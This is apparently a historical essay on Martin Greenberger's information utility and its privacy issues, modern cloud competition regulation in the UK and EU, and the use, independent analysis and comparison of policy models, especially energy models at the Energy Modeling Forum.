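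Nobody has built the combined system, so this claim has had no direct test. A check of this kind could well limit borrowing to buy shares. It would have done less about the crisis of 2008, which began in mortgages. Lenders already had those loans on computer, and they could not have predicted from the records that house prices would fall across the country.

Greenberger's proposal to sell the utility's data seems the strangest of his proposals today. As people used the utility, it would record more and more of daily life, and researchers could order custom studies from its files instead of paying for surveys. Greenberger pointed out that the utility would earn money twice from the same payment, once for handling it and again for selling information about it. He had a legitimate professional interest in these records, because microsimulation needs detailed household data, which was hard to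 get. But he didn't discuss whether subscribers should have a say, and a company that sells records has a reason to collect more of them than the service requires.

How much the utility reveals about individuals depends on what it sells. A table of average spending by 10,000 families reveals little about any one of them, and the studies Greenberger described could have been of that kind. The credit exchange, however, has to examine individuals to work.

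Others soon raised the question. In 1966 a congressional subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on computers and privacy, after advisers had proposed putting federal statistical records into one national data centre, which the government never built. That September Greenberger wrote "The Uses of Computers in Organizations" for *Information*, a special issue of Scientific American on computing. He argued that computers could play a key role in company decisions as well as doing clerical work. For example, the files a company uses to send out invoices can also show which customers pay late, and a manager can use them to decide who gets credit.

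McCarthy's opening article in the same issue supplied some of the safeguards missing from the Atlantic article. He proposed that people be able to read their own files and challenge what was in them, that the rules on access be public, and that the system record every time anyone consulted a file. A utility could still sell data under these rules, but it would be much harder to do so without the subject finding out.

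Greenberger remained optimistic. In *The Computer—Hero or Villain?* (1967), he held that a mass of statistics on students' performance, properly interpreted, could only improve teaching. This claim depends heavily on proper interpretation, and it does not address who else gets to see the statistics.

Sweden passed a national data protection law in 1973. The following year, Computers and People (formerly Computers and Automation) reported that the country had an estimated 50,000 computerised personal registers, and that private data banks could easily copy from public ones. It gave the example of a hostile power with a list of recently retired military specialists who were divorced and struggling with maintenance payments. Each of these facts is fairly ordinary, but combined they identify people to bribe. Greenberger's utility would have put many such facts in one place by design.

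### The year 2000 and the cloud

Greenberger ended with a forecast that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an on-line computer service from an information utility might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. About four in five American homes had a telephone in the early 1960s, and about 42 percent had internet access in August 2000. He was somewhat early, though not by much for a forecast made 36 years ahead.

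Greenberger was less accurate about how it would happen. Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, appeared in the early 1970s, and within about ten years ordinary people were buying their own computers. In 2000, households mostly did their computing on their own machines and used the telephone line to fetch information. In 1987, Peled's *The Next Computer Revolution* still placed a "ubiquitous intellectual utility" in the next phase of computing.

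People with their own computers then connected to the internet to reach information and other people, rather than to borrow a processor. Once the connections were fast enough, companies began renting out computing again. Amazon started selling storage and processing by the hour or the gigabyte through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006, and Microsoft and Google followed. Cloud computing, as this business is called, is close to what Greenberger described, except that its direct customers are mostly organisations. He also expected that a private industry would probably have "one or two firms of giant proportions", and his likely candidates included big users of computers, which Amazon was as an online shop.

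Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, reported in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. In the market for basic rented processing, storage and networking, AWS and Microsoft each had a share of 30 to 40 percent in the UK and the European Economic Area. Google, in third place, had 5 to 10 percent. AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

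Some of the CMA's reasons would have been familiar to Greenberger. Data centres and servers cost a great deal, a company that leaves the market can't recover most of that money, and larger suppliers have lower average costs. The CMA put more weight than he did on how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers, a problem that arises because computing, unlike electricity, involves a two-way exchange. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch in a year. Suppliers charge "egress fees" for moving data out, their services work differently, and a customer's staff may know only one of them.

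None of this proves that a regulated monopoly would have done better. Some cloud prices have fallen, and customers told the CMA that they get quality and innovation. To illustrate the stakes, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but it did not claim to have measured an overcharge of that size.

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to set rules for each firm. In March 2026 the CMA board decided to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, and the two companies offered to change their egress fees and how well their services work with others. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, called the decision a surprise and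 asked whether the regulator was making enough use of its new powers. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records its view in October that the cloud companies could do more. It also records a separate proposal to give Microsoft that status for business software.

The EU has gone a little further. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) takes the provisional view that AWS and Microsoft's Azure are gatekeepers between businesses and their customers, even though neither meets the usual numerical thresholds. If the Commission confirms this, the two companies will have six months to comply with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. The Commission had not made a final decision by early December 2026.

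## Computer models in government and energy policy

In 1964 Greenberger hoped that computers would help the government steady the economy. By 1976 federal agencies had paid for hundreds of computer models, and he was asking why officials used them so little.

A policy model is a computer model that analysts use to estimate the consequences of a public official's choices. Suppose the government caps the price of natural gas at 50 cents per thousand cubic feet, and at that price producers supply 18 trillion cubic feet a year while customers want 22 trillion. A forecast might be that there will be a shortage of 4 trillion cubic feet next year, whereas a policy model gives an estimate for each choice, perhaps a shortage of 4 trillion at 50 cents, 2 trillion at 75 cents and none at $1. To recommend the $1 price, somebody must also decide that ending the shortage is worth the higher bills.

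### Models in the Policy Process

In *Models in the Policy Process* (1976), Greenberger, Crenson and Crissey asked how governments were using models of social and economic systems, whether the models gave officials the guidance they needed and, where they didn't, why. They studied models of city operations, the national economy and the whole world. (The most famous world model of the time was the one behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 bestseller that applied Forrester's feedback methods to population, industry and natural resources.) They reported a general impression among the models' designers and funders that use in government had fallen short of expectations, most of all for policy.

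A federal survey supported this impression. At a workshop in April 1977, William Hogan, who had run the modelling for the government's main energy study, said that two out of three models in such surveys were never used. The workshop's proceedings, *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models* (National Bureau of Standards, 1979), suggest a reason. Outside contractors and grant holders, mostly universities, had built more than three-quarters of the civilian models, so the people who understood a model rarely worked in the office that was supposed to use it.

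Crissey told the workshop about one of the book's cases, a detailed model by the hydrologist Jan Leendertse of how pollution moves through Jamaica Bay, a tidal estuary in New York. City officials named five areas of policy in which they had relied on the model. Crissey and his colleagues found that nobody had run it for any of those decisions. Events moved too fast for Leendertse to update and check it, so officials asked him what he thought it would have shown, and then attributed his opinion to the model. His answers were probably about right, since he had learned a great deal about the bay by modelling it.

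### The natural gas model

Crissey knew another model much better, because he had analyzed it in detail for his dissertation at Johns Hopkins. Paul MacAvoy and Robert Pindyck at MIT had built it to compare ways of ending a shortage of natural gas. Federal rules capped the price of gas sold across state lines, at about 52 cents per thousand cubic feet by the early 1970s. Gas sold within the state that produced it was exempt and usually cost between $1.00 and $1.50, according to Hogan's *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy* (1996).

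The model had several thousand equations. MacAvoy and Pindyck ranked policies by how much each reduced the shortage, and deregulation ranked first. Hogan (2002), in *Energy Modeling for Policy Studies*, recalled that their work reached the White House discussions of 1973, and people in Congress knew it as the deregulation model.

Crissey needed about six months to learn what every equation was for. He found that MacAvoy and Pindyck had assumed a competitive gas industry, a point Congress was debating. They had also left fairness and conservation out of the ranking. MacAvoy had favoured deregulation in print before he built the model, and Crissey concluded that the builders' opinions had shaped the model rather than the other way round.

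He also found two plain faults in the model. Simulated production would have continued much as before even if no gas had been left in the ground. The model also tied production for sale within a state to the regulated interstate price. A Texas producer who already received $1.25 from Texas customers would gain nothing from a rise in the interstate ceiling from 52 cents to $1.25, but the model increased his output as if his price had more than doubled. Any simulation of deregulation therefore showed a large increase in output from producers whose circumstances had not changed.

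Congress did not follow the policy the model supported. In 1978 it passed a complicated set of price ceilings and banned gas from new power plants to save it for other uses. These measures worked badly. Hogan points out that in the early 1970s new reserves stayed plentiful for the uncapped market within states but collapsed for the capped interstate market, which is strong evidence that price mattered. By the early 1990s the country had a competitive gas market. MacAvoy and Pindyck were right that deregulation would increase supply, though their model exaggerated the amount, as Crissey said. Officials who wanted to know how much gas would come from deregulation, and how soon, needed his criticism even if they agreed with MacAvoy and Pindyck's conclusion.

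### Independent model analysis

Crissey and his co-authors wanted it to become normal for policy models to be examined by people who had neither built nor commissioned them. This is independent model analysis, which Crissey called third-party analysis. He started from the view that a policy model is "mechanized opinion". He thought nobody could prove such a model valid, because there is always another test to run, though each test it passes can raise people's confidence in it.

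The analyst begins with the political debate, listing the policies that officials might actually adopt and the points on which experts disagree, which Crissey called contention points. To find the policies for natural gas, Crissey suggested reading every bill Congress had considered. The analyst then changes the model to reflect each side's view of a contention point and runs it again. If the change alters which policy comes out best, the contention point is a critical point.

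Whether the gas industry was competitive was almost certainly a critical point, although Crissey did not have time to rebuild the model and prove it. In that case the model could support only a conditional recommendation, to deregulate if the industry was competitive and to keep regulation if it wasn't. An analyst who has adequate confidence in a model and finds no critical points can make an unconditional recommendation.

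David Kresge was assessing energy models in a project that the Electric Power Research Institute set up with the National Bureau of Economic Research. He said the more laborious part was re-estimating a model's equations from the original data and rewriting the whole program in another computer language. His team had to reproduce the builders' results exactly, including programming errors, before they could be sure they were examining the same model. One program had good documentation for every part except a section called MAIN, which turned out to contain much of the substance. Its builders had also adjusted the gas price until consumption matched the historical record, a practice that Kresge said people call calibrating in their own model and fudging in someone else's.

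At the National Bureau of Standards, one audience member said that assessing a model sounded twice as hard as building one, and wondered why such capable people didn't just build a good one. Kresge answered that an assessment cost a small fraction of what a model did. He put the cost of examining a large model in depth at $100,000 to $200,000, though he admitted this was a guess. Another participant could think of nothing less creative than a bureaucratic structure for building models. A third disputed the idea of mechanized opinion, arguing that a model exists to find out the good and bad of each proposal. Crissey agreed that this was true of a model's output but was worried about what went into it.

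A harder objection is that the independent analyst has opinions too. He chooses which disagreements to test, and he may miss a disputed point on which he and the model's builder agree. Someone also has to pay him to spend six months reading equations, and Crissey complained that all the prestige at the time went to people who built models.

### Officials, analysts and "datawars"

Five years after Greenberger and his co-authors published *Models in the Policy Process*, Warren Walker, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, judged in a paper with the same title that they would have to reach the same conclusion again (Walker, 1981). In the early projects he described, the analyst spoke briefly with the official at the start, went away to build a large model and came back with a report. By then the problem had often changed, or the official had forgotten the project.

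Walker nevertheless expected the gap between hopes and results to narrow considerably, because analysts and officials had begun to work together throughout a project. His example was a RAND study of how to protect a Dutch estuary from floods. The analysts drew up a table with a column for each option (a dam, a storm barrier, or higher dikes) and a row for each consequence, measured in its own units, and left the Dutch government to weigh the consequences. Walker also expected officials to have terminals in their offices and run small, linked models themselves. He was right about the terminals, but his view that close contact solves the problem is less persuasive, because an official who helps to shape a model can also shape it towards the answer he wants.

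Walker counted a study as successful only if it influenced a decision. Kraemer and King (1986), in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, looked at models that federal agencies did use routinely, and found that demand from politicians and officials for a model's results mattered more than the supply of good models. They often wanted results to support their side of a political argument. In 1976 the House Agriculture Committee built its own simple model of the food stamp programme because its conservative members thought the existing one had a liberal bias. The Congressional Budget Office acquired the same welfare models as the department it was checking.

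In *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (1992), King and Kraemer called this "datawars" and argued that it did some good. Model builders have to write down what they include and leave out. Opponents can then negotiate over those choices, using the model as a common language for setting the terms of the debate. Bluffing is also harder when both sides have a copy of the model, since crude tampering tends to produce absurd results elsewhere.

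Their best example was the Treasury's model of personal income tax, a microsimulation of the kind Greenberger had worked on in the 1950s. It took 50,000 tax returns, adjusted them for expected changes in income and population, and applied a proposed law to each. Officials ran it almost 1,500 times in 1980, largely because politicians of both parties wanted to avoid proposing something foolish. The model was less useful when enthusiasm for a proposal was high. Congress passed the Reagan tax cuts even though the model had correctly shown that they would reduce revenue.

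Kraemer and King chose successful models, so their cases cannot show how often models succeed. The benefits also depend on both sides being able to afford a model and the staff to run it. Where the two sides can't agree on ground rules, lawmakers may see their competing forecasts as little more than lobbying tools, a problem described in *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures* in Issues in Science and Technology.

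### The Energy Modeling Forum

The oil embargo of 1973 made energy the busiest field for policy models, and Greenberger turned to it after the 1976 book. The Energy Modeling Forum began at Stanford University in 1976 (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982, *Modeling for insights, not numbers*), after the Electric Power Research Institute proposed it. Hogan, who presented the forum's work at the 1977 workshop, said he was working on it with Greenberger. Greenberger therefore helped start the forum, but who first had the idea is undocumented.

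The Forum compares several models on one question. The organisers pick the question and assemble a working group of modellers and people from government and industry. The group agrees on common assumptions, each team of modellers runs its own model using them, and the group tries to explain why the results differ. In the first study, about thirty people spent roughly six months examining whether the American economy could grow if energy became scarce. The six models they used divided the economy into anywhere from two to about a hundred sectors.

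The group explained most of the results with a model small enough to work out by hand. Energy made up about 4 percent of the economy by value. Hogan compared the economy to a stew made from one elephant and one rabbit, which would taste very much like elephant. In symbols,

Y^r = 0.04 E^r + 0.96 R^r, with r = (s − 1)/s

where Y is total output, E is energy and R is everything else that goes into production, each set to 1 at the start. The number s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily firms can replace energy with other things. If energy doubles in price relative to everything else, firms use 7 percent less of it per unit of other inputs when s is 0.1, and 38 percent less when s is 0.7. To find the effect of halving energy use, set E to 0.5, leave R at 1, and subtract the cost of the energy from output to get gross national product (GNP).

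| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in GNP when energy use halves |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 percent |
| 0.3 | 4 percent |
| 0.7 | 1 percent |

Hogan reported the top and bottom figures, and the middle one follows from the same formula. Four of the six models allowed a good deal of substitution, and two allowed almost none. Much of the apparent dispute over large, obscure programs was therefore about one number, which an official could ask about without reading any equations.

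At first, the small model's formula predicted a considerably smaller fall in GNP than the roughly 4 percent in one of the full models. Dale Jorgenson, who had helped to build that full model, suggested that scarce energy makes machinery less profitable, so people invest less and the country ends up with less machinery. The group changed the formula to hold the return on investment steady, and the results came much closer.

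Sweeney (1983), in *Energy Model Comparison*, thought systematic comparison could find errors, clarify disagreements and help people choose a model, and this is a good example. The Forum's method checks less than Kresge's, because the teams ran their own programs and fixed any run that went wrong before sending in the numbers. Hogan said the Forum was only explaining the models, not assessing them.

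In *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, Huntington (2021) credits Greenberger and Richard Richels with naming this approach "forum analysis" in 1979. At the time, they wondered whether model analysis would become a recognised profession with its own laboratories. Model comparison, at least, has flourished, and groups in Europe, Asia and Latin America now compare models of climate policy. The UN's climate panel draws on their results.

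### Caught Unawares

Greenberger's *Caught Unawares: The Energy Decade in Retrospect* (1983), written with Garry Brewer, Hogan and Milton Russell, looked back at the large energy studies of the 1970s. They compared the quality of each study with the attention and influence it had. Summarizing the result in 1987, Greenberger and Hogan wrote that the best analyses had received the least attention and had the least immediate influence. Timing, clarity and agreement with the beliefs of people in power had counted for more. They allowed that Amory Lovins, who argued for efficiency and small renewable sources, might be an exception, because he had challenged those beliefs and had still been heard after repeating his message tirelessly.

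The finding depends on the ranking by quality, about which experts can disagree. Hogan was also helping to judge a field in which he had done some of the most prominent work. The word "immediate" also limits the finding, as Hogan's own study shows.

President Nixon announced Project Independence in November 1973, which aimed to free the country from foreign energy by 1980. Eric Zausner, the official in charge of the study, assembled task forces with hundreds of full-time analysts, and Hogan's group built a model to combine their findings. The model covered seven fuels in nine regions. It started from a guess at all 63 prices, calculated demand, found the cheapest way to meet it and compared the resulting supply prices with the guess, then repeated the calculation until the two sets of prices agreed. Zausner could ask for a change in the morning and see the results before lunch.

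Some of the model's results surprised the people who ran it. When they tightened its emission standards for power plants to limit coal use, coal use rose. The standards applied only to new plants, so it was more profitable for companies to keep running the old ones, which burned more coal for the same power. Hogan took this as the mark of a good model, because the result was obvious once somebody had seen it.

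The model also showed that energy independence could not be achieved by 1980. Zausner joked that his task was to redefine "independence" and "1980". A proposal to spend $100 billion on subsidies for domestic energy later faded away, which Hogan credits partly to the analysis. The model got plenty of attention, not all of it favorable. In 1977 the head of the Federal Energy Administration, the agency that ran it, said that econometric studies of fuels were not worth the paper they were written on.

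Officials could also accept an analysis but miss its point. Nearly everyone supported a national oil reserve, which was meant to soften a sudden price jump through early, rapid sales. Oil rose from $16 a barrel in July 1990 to $30 in September, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The government held 587 million barrels but, apart from a small test sale that autumn, sold none until January 1991, because senior officials saw the reserve as a last resort.

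### Errors that models share

Energy forecasters as a group had been badly wrong. Hogan, citing his 1987 work with Greenberger, reports that published projections of total energy demand fell at a compound rate of 7 percent a year between 1972 and 1983. This is the rate at which successive projections were lowered, not the rate at which demand was expected to shrink. Over those 11 years, the projections fell by about 55 percent (0.93^11 ≈ 0.45).

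In 1972 the Interior Department expected the United States to use about 192 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000. The country used about 99. A 55 percent cut would have lowered the department's figure to 86, so forecasters who revised at that pace would have ended up somewhat too low.

Forecasters had made the opposite mistake in the 1960s. Resources' *Energy the Loss of Innocence* reports that American energy use was projected to grow 3 to 3.5 percent a year but actually grew 4.2 percent. Projections for Western Europe and Japan were also too low. In both decades most forecasters expected recent trends to continue, and comparing their projections would have shown reassuring agreement.

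Comparing models is a weak safeguard against errors they share. Suppose six models are each typically wrong by 20 percent for separate reasons, and all six are wrong by another 20 percent for the same reason. If the separate errors are independent, averaging the models reduces those errors to about 8 percent but leaves the shared error at 20 percent. Huntington reports that US government economists once learned from a comparison that their model's estimate of the cost of cutting emissions was close to the average of ten models. They could answer anyone who accused them of choosing a model for its low estimate, but they still did not know whether all ten were wrong.

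Comparing models can reveal an assumption they share if the right people take part. All six models in the Forum's first study assumed full employment, so none could estimate the damage from another sudden embargo. The modellers knew this, but many users of their results did not. Hogan reckoned that the Forum's senior advisers, who included business executives and members of Congress, were about ten times as interested in such short-run shocks as in the long-run question the models could be used to answer. The Forum later ran a study of energy shocks, the seventh on Huntington and colleagues' list.

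Checking models against events is a more direct test. In a backcast, analysts give a model the actual figures for its inputs, such as economic growth, and see how closely it reproduces what happened. According to Huntington, backcasts of past policies often find that climate measures cost less than many models had indicated, because real markets adjust more flexibly than the models assume. A whole group of models can share such an error. Huntington would rather each team ran its backcasts alone, since teams in a joint study would compete to match a record they already know. Kresge had seen how easily a model builder can match the record by adjusting one price. An outside analyst could check for such adjustments by rerunning the model, but Huntington cites a 2012 review of twelve energy models which found that, in most cases, outsiders could not reproduce the results.
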